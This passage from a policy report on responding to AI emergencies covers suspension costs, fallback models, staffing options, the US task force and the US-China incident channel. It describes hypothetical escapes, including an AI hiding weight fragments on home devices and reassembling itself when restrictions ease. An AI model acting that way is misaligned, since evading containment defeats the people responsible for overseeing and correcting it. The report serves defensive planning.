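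Generators can also fail for the same reason as the grid. When Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, Bellevue Hospital had generators on its 13th floor, but their fuel pumps were in the basement, which flooded. Staff and soldiers carried fuel up the stairs, but the hospital eventually had to evacuate its patients. A monthly generator test would not have exposed this weakness, because the basement would have been dry during the test.

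### The cost of a 72-hour suspension

This example uses illustrative numbers for one provider with four critical customers. The hourly harm is what each customer and the people it serves would lose with no AI system, including a crude dollar value for harm to patients. Without a fallback, that harm continues for all 72 hours. With one, it continues in full until the customer has switched to the older model, and after that the only loss is the work that model can't do.

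| Customer | Harm per hour | Time to switch | Work the older model can do | Cost without fallback | Cost with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | $0.5 million | 1 hour | 80% | $36 million | $7.6 million |
| Payments company | $1 million | 2 hours | 90% | $72 million | $9 million |
| Food distributor | $0.25 million | 12 hours | 60% | $18 million | $9 million |
| Benefits agency | $0.25 million | 4 hours | 50% | $18 million | $9.5 million |
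| **Total** | **$2 million** | | | **$144 million** | **$35.1 million** |

For the hospital group, the first hour costs $0.5 million and the other 71 cost $0.1 million each, which makes $7.6 million.

If the provider has computers for only half of this demand, which is enough for the hospitals and the payments company, the total is $52.6 million. The first half of the capacity saves $91.4 million and the second half only another $17.5 million, so a government that can't pay for everything should still pay for the first half. It also has to set the order of priority in advance, because every customer will claim to be essential during the emergency.

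A cheaper suspension is also easier to justify, which is why Gruetzemacher expects leaders to order containment more readily if it does less collateral damage. Under the earlier rule, the threshold for acting is C/(B + C), where C is now the cost of the suspension. If the suspension would prevent $600 million of harm in a real emergency, the net benefit B is $600 million minus C, so the threshold is C divided by $600 million.

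| Fallback capacity | Cost of suspension | Probability needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $144 million | 24% |
| Half | $52.6 million | 8.8% |
| Full | $35.1 million | 5.9% |

The alarm in the earlier example, with a 16% chance of being real, would justify the suspension only if there were a fallback. Even an unreliable fallback would be enough. If the older model ran at half capacity and had a one-in-five chance of failing too, the expected cost would be $70.9 million and the threshold about 12%.

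It is less certain that real leaders would behave this way. A minister may worry more about blame for a visible shutdown than about the average outcome, and even a suspension that causes little disruption attracts blame. Gruetzemacher also suggests that a hostile AI might be deterred from attempting a takeover if it expected people to carry out a threat to contain it. This is speculative because it assumes that the AI weighs such threats and has something to lose by failing, but the case for a fallback doesn't depend on it.

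### From containment to recovery

Responders have to confirm that the threat is gone before they restore anything. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment without removing the threat essentially recreates the conditions that made containment necessary. OpenAI learned this on a small scale in July 2026, when it resumed its tests too soon.

After an accident, removing the threat may only require switching off whatever let the systems coordinate. A hostile system could be much harder to remove. In one of Gruetzemacher's hypothetical examples, it splits its weights among many home devices and leaves a small program that monitors the news. When the news shows that restrictions are easing, the program reassembles the system, which now has information about why its first attempt failed. Nobody can search every device for such fragments, so responders might restore power but keep some networks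 disconnected, or replace suspect equipment.

Checks like these take time, as ordinary cyberattacks show. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals forced onto backup procedures by a successful attack stay on them for more than 24 days on average, at a cost of $10 million. In May 2021 Ireland's health service shut down all its IT systems to stop an attack by criminals who had encrypted its data. The criminals handed over a decryption key within a week, but restoring nearly all the systems took until September. A 72-hour suspension may therefore be optimistic for a hostile AI. In the illustrative example, each extra day costs $48 million without a fallback and $10.2 million with a full one, so a fallback also makes it cheaper to take the time to check properly.

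Services should then return in stages. Since the outage, CrowdStrike has released this kind of update to a small test group first and then to progressively larger groups. It pauses at each stage to collect data and reverses the update if something goes wrong. An AI provider could restore a suspended model this way, starting with customers who would lose little if it misbehaved. A fallback would let hospitals wait until last, whereas without one they would demand to go first and become the test group.

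Responders also need to watch for a recurrence, and the older model should stay ready while they do. The provider can monitor its own model, but someone else should check whether the services that depend on it are working. Tully and colleagues knew of no organisation in the United States that could monitor hospitals' technology in near-real time. Their scanning method could fill part of that gap cheaply. Monitoring may have to continue for months after the legal emergency ends, because a dormant copy of the model could reappear at any time.

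Compensation is slow if nobody has arranged it beforehand. CrowdStrike's standard contract limits its liability to the fees a customer has paid, and Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the losses it counted. Computer Weekly reports that a judge dismissed a lawsuit by airline passengers in 2025 and another by shareholders in January 2026, while Delta's lawsuit was still in progress. *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that two years after the outage, United was suing the one insurer that had refused to pay its $5 million share of a claim.

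An official suspension may also prove unnecessary. In that case the customers have done nothing wrong and the provider may not have either, so the state should probably pay. A fund could make a first payment to essential services within days and recover the money later from a provider that was at fault. It should pay less to organisations that never tested a fallback, or they will have little reason to keep one.

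The investigation finishes last but has to begin during containment, because repairs destroy evidence. A technician who wipes a server to get a hospital working again may erase the only record of what the AI system did there. Responders should copy the logs and disks first, unless patients can't wait. CrowdStrike published a preliminary account after five days and a detailed one after 18, and says it hired two outside firms to review its code. That is a good pace for a company examining a mistake in its own software, but an AI system that hid evidence of its actions would take longer to investigate. Other providers using similar models would need the preliminary findings before restarting them.

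## Placing and staffing the institution within a country

A backstop institution needs a duty officer to read developers' reports at night, an analyst to check them against cloud providers' records, and an official to sign orders to halt. A government could put these staff in a new agency, a unit inside its cyber or civil emergency agency, an expanded version of its AI testing institute, or a small office attached to the head of government. The choice determines which laws they can use and how soon they can start.

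### Four possible homes

A *new agency* can have exactly the powers the job requires, and a head whom ministers can't easily dismiss. But it needs a law, a budget and secure offices, and it has to recruit all its staff from a small pool of specialists, so it could take years to become useful. After that, it would be easy to cut during long periods without an emergency, because it would have little to show for its funding.

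An *AI unit in the cyber or civil emergency agency* could start much sooner. The host already has staff on duty overnight, contacts in hospitals and power companies, and experience of running a crisis, but it knows less about AI. A cyber agency would be good at closing the security hole an agent came through, but it might struggle to judge whether the agent had left copies of itself behind. The unit would also share its host's problems. CISA, the American cyber agency, would be an obvious host, but it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a mid-2026 guide from Horizon, an organisation that places experts in federal offices.

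An *expanded testing institute* would have the most relevant skills. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* sets out the most detailed plan of this kind. The plan would enlarge the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models within the Commerce Department, into a "CAISI+" with separate directorates for evaluation, emergency response and research. By law, its director would be the principal adviser to the President and the National Security Council on AI risks. The director could put warnings into the President's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of the Council's senior committees. These powers would address a common failure, in which people who understand a threat can't get a meeting with officials who can act on it.

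The plan is weaker on the response itself. Its staffing breakdown has shares for research, security testing, policy and support, but none for duty officers. It suggests building up evaluation before full emergency capacity, and it leaves legal powers for later study. An institute that tests models also has a conflict of interest, because if it has judged a model safe, its staff have a reason to play down the first evidence that they were wrong.

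A *coordinator in the head of government's office* can convene ministers within an hour, which matters when a crisis involves hospitals, banks and power companies at once. Wasil, Smith and colleagues made an early case for roughly this kind of office in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). They examined three scenarios: an AI system that escapes control while speeding up AI research, a foreign actor that steals model weights, and a published model that helps someone make a biological weapon. For each, they asked whether the US government would detect the threat, alert the right people and respond in time.

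The most useful finding from Wasil and colleagues is that a warning might not get from the official who receives it to someone who understands it. A junior official might not know whom to tell about an alarming report, or might tell a senior official who lacks the background to see why it matters. Wasil and colleagues therefore proposed an office to forecast dangerous capabilities, write response plans, coordinate agencies and alert the President. They also proposed at least one government hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency.

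Their model was the White House pandemic office, which Congress created after COVID-19. An office so close to the president depends on the president's interest, and in 2025 the Trump administration left this one almost without staff, although the law that created it was still in force.

| Home | Speed | Technical skill | Legal authority | Independence | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agency | Slow to create, fast afterwards | Has to recruit everyone | Whatever the legislature grants | High, if its head has a fixed term | Has to build secure facilities |
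| Unit in the cyber or civil emergency agency | Fast from the start | Strong on networks or logistics, weak on AI | Existing emergency powers, which may not reach developers | Moderate | Good in a cyber agency, mixed elsewhere |
| Expanded testing institute | Limited by office hours | Best | Often none | Weakened by its own past judgments and its need for developers' goodwill | Used to companies' secrets, less so to intelligence |
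| Coordinator beside the head of government | Fast at convening, slow at anything practical | Thin | Borrowed from ministers | Low | High |

Most countries should probably make the institution a unit of their cyber or civil emergency agency and give the unit a legal right to call on the testing institute's staff. A testing institute can lend an expert for a weekend, but it can't quickly set up a night desk and a national contact list. The law should give the head of the unit personal power to declare an emergency, so that the head of the host agency can't delay the decision. A country whose emergency agency works poorly should choose a different arrangement.

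The unit should not belong to a department whose main job is to promote AI. Until September 2012, Japan's nuclear safety regulator was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the Fukushima accident on collusion between the regulator, the government and the plant's operator, and an independent regulator then took over.

Somani and colleagues add tasks that any host would have to take on. They want governments to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, track computing resources, and set up protected channels for developers' employees. Tracking is especially relevant to a duty officer, who needs to know which sites have enough machines to run an escaped system. They divide their recommendations among governments, developers and testing institutes, each of which can assume that another is responsible if there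 is no lead agency.

### The American task force

The United States has chosen something close to a coordinator, at least for now. On 4 October 2026 President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, named after his administration's official term for AI. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the vice president and the defence secretary among the members, so it should have little trouble getting an agency's attention.

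The force has less power than its membership suggests. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the charter asks for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, and that officials expect industry to be the main vehicle for managing risks. Clayton can't order a company to do much. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill reported in May, has a section denying police, subpoena and law-enforcement powers to the holder of his office. The force would have to rely on the powers of its members' departments, which are poorly suited to AI emergencies.

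The force is also temporary. Its report to the President is to cover topics including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the force's 120 days run from its creation, or on 12 February if they run from 15 October, when it adopted its charter, as Stan counts them. The President can extend the work or move it to a permanent agency. Moving it would address one objection from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who told CNN that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. But the next president could still easily abolish an agency created by presidential order.

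At its first formal meeting, the force commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Clayton told an interviewer that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk. He has also said that "the risk of not being first is high", and his instructions are to keep the United States in the lead. Policing the industry conflicts with staying in the lead when a halt would delay an American company by several weeks. Japan's nuclear ministry usually resolved the same conflict in the industry's favour.

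Below the force, the work is spread across several agencies. An executive order of June 2026 gave the NSA the job of testing which models are dangerous enough to need special handling, according to SOFX's *Trump signs AI order putting NSA at center*. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse that ranks software flaws and organises repairs. Horizon reports that CAISI is only consulted on the design of the tests, and that the Treasury had very little to do with AI policy six months earlier. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate AI investigations and act as the department's contact point for Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

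Each of these assignments makes some sense. The NSA has some of the government's best technical staff, and the Treasury knows the banks. But an official with an urgent AI problem could plausibly call any of five offices, which is close to the confusion Wasil and colleagues described in 2024. The think tank CNAS (2025) had also warned that the government's AI Action Plan left open questions about authorities, and listed incident response among three capacities Washington needed to build. The force could make a simple improvement before February by naming one office to take calls for all five.

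The most concrete progress since then has been within the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to put minimum internal controls in place by the end of January. These measures are preventive, and the accord is voluntary. An auditor working inside a developer could give the government valuable early warning, but only if the contract lets the auditor contact the government without first asking the developer.

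California may move sooner. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to have independently verified plans for carrying it out, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). California is well placed to do some of this work because several of the largest developers have their headquarters there and its Office of Emergency Services already receives their incident reports. However, a state doesn't have access to foreign intelligence, and its order might conflict with a federal one, which would delay a developer's response while it got legal advice on which to obey.

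### China, Britain, the European Union and Australia

China placed AI within its general emergency system by listing AI security incidents in its national emergency plan of February 2025. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* treats this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks, but the listing alone is weak evidence because adding a hazard to a list takes little effort.

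The system behind the list is substantial, though. Chinese emergency law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. It grades most disasters on four levels, from ordinary to especially serious, according to the harm and the area affected. In principle, county governments handle ordinary events, cities handle larger ones, and provinces take command of the two most serious levels. The central government steps in when a province can't cope. Officials in every province know this procedure, so they don't have to invent a chain of command during an AI emergency.

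The grading suits floods better than AI agents. A flood has a location, and a county official can see it getting worse. An agent spread across rented servers in six provinces might look ordinary in each and never reach the level at which a province takes over. China could fix this by referring every suspected loss of control straight to a national team, just as countries report even a single case of smallpox to WHO.

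Britain has most of the parts of such an institution, but they are spread across separate organisations. Its AI Security Institute tests models, and the National Cyber Security Centre helps victims of serious cyberattacks. In a crisis, ministers and officials meet in the Cabinet Office through a system known as COBR, usually led by the department responsible for that kind of emergency. This works well when everyone agrees which department should lead. If a faulty model disrupted hospitals and banks at the same time, the health, finance and technology departments would each have a claim to lead. The government could prevent this dispute by naming a lead department in advance for AI failures of unknown cause. The AI Security Institute would still depend on agreements with developers for access to their models.

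The European Union's AI Office can examine models without their developers' agreement, which gives it an advantage over Britain. A panel of independent scientists can also formally alert the office to a dangerous model. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, also has a round-the-clock Emergency Response Coordination Centre that arranges help between countries after floods and earthquakes. But the office and the centre belong to different departments, and national governments control the police, hospitals and power grids. An alert from the scientists on a Friday night would therefore reach an office built for regulation rather than emergency response. The Commission could have the coordination centre receive these alerts, with a few AI Office specialists on call to support it.

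Australia's planned regulator won't by itself provide someone to take charge at night, but the National Emergency Management Agency already runs a 24-hour situation room. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach could have gone there, provided the duty staff had a one-page guide explaining what it meant.

Published budgets and headcounts are patchy, and they measure different things.

| Body | Published resources | What the figure covers |
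|---|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | $10 million a year in mid-2025 | The whole centre, mostly for testing and standards |
| CAISI+, a proposal | $155–275 million to set up, then $67–155 million a year, with 80–150 technical staff | Testing, research and emergency response |
| Office of the National Cyber Director, United States | A few dozen staff in mid-2026 | All national cyber policy |
| AI Security Institute, United Kingdom | £100 million at its start | Initial funding, not a yearly budget |
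| AI Office, European Union | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Regulation, research policy and support for industry, as well as safety |
| AI Safety Institute, Australia | A$29.9 million | Funding to establish the institute |

None of the existing bodies publishes a budget figure for emergency response. The Federation of American Scientists puts CAISI's budget at about a tenth of its British counterpart's, but the comparison is imprecise if it sets a yearly sum against Britain's initial funding. Even the low end of the federation's proposal would give CAISI almost seven times its mid-2025 budget.

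### What a duty team costs

A team that only answers calls and starts a response would be much cheaper than CAISI+. After holidays, illness and training, one employee can cover about 1,650 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so filling one post around the clock takes between five and six people. Having one duty officer and one AI analyst always on duty would take 11. The team could also keep one specialist in digital forensics and one in data-centre operations on call at all times, with six people sharing each role. Seven managers, planners and lawyers would bring the total to 30. At an illustrative $300,000 each, including overheads, the team would cost $9 million a year, nearly as much as the whole of CAISI in mid-2025.

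Most of that money would pay analysts to wait for calls. At the earlier estimate of 20 serious reports a month, an analyst at a night desk would often see none during a shift. If the host agency's existing duty officers took the calls, 18 people at the testing institute could share the three on-call roles and spend most of their time testing models. If on-call duty took up a fifth of their time, it would cost about $1.1 million, plus $2.1 million for the seven permanent staff. The total of $3.2 million is roughly a third of the cost of a separate team. However, the on-call analyst might need an hour to wake up, get to a secure room and start reading logs, so the duty officer must be able to start an alert without the analyst when an agent is spreading quickly.

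The cheaper arrangement also runs out of staff sooner. During a three-week emergency, all 18 specialists would work shifts, so the institute would stop testing new models at a time when a rival developer might be about to release one.

#### Security clearances

Some team members need security clearances, because the attacker may be a foreign government and the evidence may come from spies. Vetting often takes many months, so it has to be finished before they are needed. A hospital manager who has to disconnect a system has probably never been vetted, so the duty officer may be unable to share a warning that would protect patients. The team should therefore write a version of each warning that leaves out the source but keeps the instructions.

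There is a similar argument about where testing belongs. Horizon notes that OpenAI and others objected to placing evaluations in an intelligence agency and favoured a civilian one. OpenAI has an interest in a friendlier evaluator, but a civilian agency would also share results more easily with the organisations that must act on them.

#### Access to models and computers

Analysts can learn a lot from logs at the developer's premises, but to find out what a model can do, or whether a proposed fix works, they may need to run the model on machines that neither the developer nor the model could have tampered with. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that a cluster of 128 to 512 advanced processors would be enough for evaluations. That is about 1% to 3% of the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its large Llama models.

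Security is the expensive part, because a government computer holding several companies' model weights would be a major target for foreign spies. The proposal calls for a site, cut off from outside networks, that could withstand attacks by other states. It recommends that the centre not host weights until it has such a site and suggests borrowing secure machines from the Energy Department's laboratories in the meantime. Smaller countries will probably have to rely on the developer's equipment or an ally's.

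The June order calls for developers to voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. That helps with products close to release, but it could easily miss an internal test like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. To learn more about developers' internal work, Wasil and colleagues suggested that officials interview researchers at the three to five leading developers every month, and that the government place its own auditors inside the companies, as it places resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Monthly interviews require few enough resources to begin immediately. Resident auditors would learn more, but they might grow too friendly with the companies' engineers, so the government should rotate them.

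### Experts on loan

A government can't afford a permanent team that includes everyone a large emergency requires, so it has to borrow people, and the best candidates mostly work for frontier developers. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president told the personnel office to create an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of vetted outside experts. A reserve like this could add dozens of people within a day if the vetting and contracts are finished beforehand.

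Suppose three developers each supply ten of the reserve's 30 experts, and one developer's AI agent escapes. That developer's ten experts know the system best, but they work for the company under investigation and may own shares in it. The other 20 work for its competitors, which might gain if the government kept its product offline and would want to see its code. A rule excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would therefore leave no experts to respond.

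The institution should separate the jobs. The developer's engineers can explain the system and carry out instructions while someone from outside the company watches. Experts from competitors can work on general problems, such as tracing network traffic, without seeing trade secrets. Government staff, academics and independent testers should judge whether the system is safe to restart, and an official with no financial interest should sign the decision. Everyone on the list should declare their shareholdings when they join, because there won't be time to check them during an emergency. Independent testers are scarce, however. Only three outside researchers examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices, so a government that wants more of them will have to pay some between emergencies.

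Industry could have a larger role in the United States. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have had one for decades, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair. Such a body could keep the list of experts current, run a shared technical hotline and write standard shutdown plans, probably faster than a government department could. It should not decide when an emergency exists or when a suspended model can return, because its members would pay for it and each would either own the model in question or compete with it.

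## Arranging a response across borders

A national institution can give orders only where its own law applies, but an AI system can easily operate in several countries at once. Suppose a Californian developer rents servers in Ireland, and one of its agents breaks into a hospital network in Kenya. Kenyan officials can disconnect the hospital but can't stop the agent. Irish officials could have the servers switched off, but nobody has told them about the attack. American officials can reach the developer, which holds the logs, but they may not treat a Kenyan hospital as urgent. In the Medicare breach, a mild case of the same problem, OpenAI warned Australia, rather than the US government doing so.

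Governments need to agree on four functions before an emergency:

- *Warning*: who tells whom that a system has escaped or that a dangerous flaw exists, and how soon.
- *Shared assessment*: who combines the evidence, so that countries don't treat one escaped system as six unrelated break-ins.
- *Assistance*: who lends experts, computers or a replacement model, and on what terms for cost, liability and access to data.
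- *Joint halts*: how several countries cut off the same system at the same moment.

Joint halts are the most demanding form of cross-border response. If copies of an agent are running in 12 countries, and each country independently has a 95% chance of stopping its copies within the hour, the chance that all 12 succeed is 0.95^12, or about 54%. One surviving copy might be enough for the agent to start again. Warning other countries is much easier, and the United States and China have started with that.

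### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China announced an incident channel at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), includes commitments to a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI is "super intelligence", the administration's term) and a dialogue on risks and benefits. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the same two commitments but uses the term AI. It adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

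The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new name, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, according to NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue*. Neither text defines an incident, which matters more than the name. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

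The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, described a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. One aim, he said, was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

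Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but does not mention guardrails. Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written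 statement released after the talks.

| Commitment | Basis | Operating by late November? | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both governments' written texts | No public report that it had opened | Which incidents count, who staffs it, what follows an alert |
| AI dialogue | Both written texts, with a meeting due in November | No public report of that meeting | Who attends and what they can decide |
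| Guardrails | Trump's spoken remarks | No | Content, timing and application, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's spoken account | No written terms to apply | What counts as a major operation, and how either side would check |

### What the channel could carry

The threshold for an alert will determine how often the channel is used. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an alert might be due whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on severe physical damage or economic loss, and gives the example of an unintended AI cyberattack that disables a hospital. A break-in like the Medicare breach would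 call for an alert under Triolo's test but not Chan's. Judging by developers' disclosures since July, Triolo's test would also produce several alerts in some months, and each would reveal something about a weakness to a rival. A sensible compromise is to send routine notices between technical staff and reserve urgent calls for the kind of harm Chan describes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says both leaders should hear quickly about anything that affects the control of nuclear weapons.

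Lee and Hedlin raise a more basic objection in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October column for Project Syndicate. They argue that the companies in both countries don't currently supply the information the channel would need to carry. No American federal law specifically requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. The White House accord that six companies signed in September sets no reporting deadlines. The Commerce Department's testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart, so it can't easily gather the information itself.

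China's government can order companies to do almost anything, but Lee and Hedlin write that several agencies share oversight of AI and some of them lack technical skill. Many of the most experienced experts work at private research institutes, which have no authority to inspect a company's logs. Lee and Hedlin want China to connect this expertise with official authority, and the United States to make testing and reporting compulsory.

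The objection is right about the United States, except that California requires some reports. Those reports go to a state emergency office that has no part in foreign policy, and the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's reporting threshold. The federal government would have learned of the attack only if OpenAI had volunteered the information or the press had reported it.

Even without prompt reports, a channel could be useful because a government that suffers an attack can call and ask whether it was intended. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, warns that AI-enabled cyber incidents could easily look like intentional escalation where major powers deeply mistrust each other. But a denial is weak evidence. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that an attack was deliberate, and the other government calls it an accident. An innocent government would always say that,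 and a guilty one might say it 90% of the time, so the probability of a deliberate attack falls only to 0.45/0.95, or 47%.

A message that arrives before the victim notices the attack is much more convincing, because few attackers warn their targets. Suppose, for illustration, that innocent governments send such a warning 30% of the time and guilty ones 2% of the time. The warning then lowers the probability that the sender is guilty from 50% to 6%. Lee and Hedlin's objection matters so much because a government can send this warning only if its developers have already reported the incident.

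### The record of crisis hotlines

The best precedent is the direct line between Washington and Moscow. The two governments set it up in 1963, after official messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, both used it to explain what their forces were doing. Operators sent test messages every hour, so each side knew that the equipment worked and that somebody was on duty.

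Lines to Beijing have a poorer record. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador couldn't get senior Chinese officials to take his calls for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The line worked both times, but Chinese officials chose not to answer, perhaps because they had no instructions yet or wanted to show displeasure. As the Hugging Face attack showed, AI agents can spread a long way in half a day, so a silence of that length would be damaging.

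A message can also get through but have little effect. In October 2016 the Obama administration complained to Russia about interference in the American election, using a cyber channel the two countries had agreed on three years earlier, but Russia denied responsibility.

Regular, low-level contact has lasted longer. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing mechanism informed by the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues survive if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The maritime talks only partly support this. China cancelled them in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed in April 2024. The arrangement survived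 the dispute but was unavailable when tensions were highest.

The two countries' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, did worse. The United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the talks modest. Later that year the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed.

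The new channel should therefore connect two permanent duty desks, run by career officials with technical training who can send a warning without first asking a minister. Each warning should be useful even if nobody replies, so it should list the addresses the agent is using and explain how to block them. The desks could exchange a test message every day. Such a channel is compatible with rivalry, and aisafetychina, a newsletter on AI safety in China, quotes a Chinese expert who prefers narrow arrangements like this because they consider a sweeping framework unrealistic. The channel would help Kenya or Australia only if one of the two governments passed its warnings on.

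### What three past crises can show

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for Chatham House, that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding international coordination close to impossible for now. They think a serious AI crisis could briefly make it possible, so governments should prepare beforehand. They recommend draft treaties that countries could adopt quickly, agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks, diplomatic back-channels, and formal crisis duties for the public institutes that test AI models.

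Wilkinson and colleagues draw on three case studies. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks. After the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locks computers and demands payment, spread around the world in May 2017, governments strengthened their cyber agencies. COVID-19 is a cautionary example because the global response was disjointed. They conclude that governance prompted by a crisis works best when it builds on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring.

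The response to the financial crisis fits this pattern. The Financial Stability Board was an enlarged version of a forum that finance ministries and central banks had founded in 1999. At the height of the panic, the Federal Reserve lent foreign central banks more than $500 billion through exchange arrangements called swap lines, which it could open quickly because the central banks already knew and trusted each other. The nuclear conventions of 1986 also fit, since diplomats finished them within five months of Chernobyl partly because the IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects.

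Still, three cases can't establish the conclusion. Relevant institutions already existed in all three crises, so none shows how governments would have managed without them. COVID-19 even seems to be evidence against it. WHO had binding rules, contacts in nearly every country and decades of experience, but this was clearly not enough to stop dozens of governments from restricting exports of medical supplies in the spring of 2020. One plausible explanation for the difference is that the central banks could create and lend money on their own authority, while WHO could only advise.

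The response to WannaCry also had modest results. Just over six weeks after the attack, another malicious program, NotPetya, spread partly through the same Windows flaw and did about $10 billion of damage, although Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw in March.

A better test would include bodies that governments created during an emergency. In September 2014 the UN set up a special mission to fight Ebola in West Africa. It had to find offices and staff and set up a chain of command during the epidemic, and cases in Liberia were already falling by the time it was fully operating. This supports Wilkinson and colleagues' conclusion, though one more case doesn't settle it. Fairly weak evidence is enough to justify following their practical advice, since drafting a treaty that nobody signs would waste little effort.

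### Three international designs

Governments could extend the existing international bodies so that each handles the AI emergencies that cause its own type of harm. WHO would handle outbreaks, the IAEA nuclear accidents and the Financial Stability Board market failures. This could begin almost at once, but cyberattacks have no equivalent world body. The closest substitutes are a UN directory of national contacts, which opened in 2024, and informal ties between national response teams. No existing body covers loss of control of AI. Each body would also need its own AI analysts, who are already scarce.

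A single AI body would solve both problems, because every country would know whom to call and the body could hire one good team of analysts for everyone. But the IAEA took more than three years to create, from President Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 to July 1957, even though both superpowers wanted it. Wilkinson and colleagues see no comparable interest now, because the United States can regulate its own companies if it wishes and has little reason to accept international limits on them. The UN has created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but neither runs emergency operations.

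The remaining option is to link the national centres that countries are building anyway. Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, but it works on testing, and China was not a founder. National centres have legal powers that no international body is likely to get, but each answers to its own government, which may prefer to protect a domestic company.

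A network also becomes more complicated as it grows. If each of 30 centres makes a separate agreement with every other, they need 435 agreements (30 × 29 / 2). They need only 30 if each centre instead signs one with a small secretariat that receives every alert and forwards it under standard terms.

| Design | Warning | Shared assessment | Assistance | Joint halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
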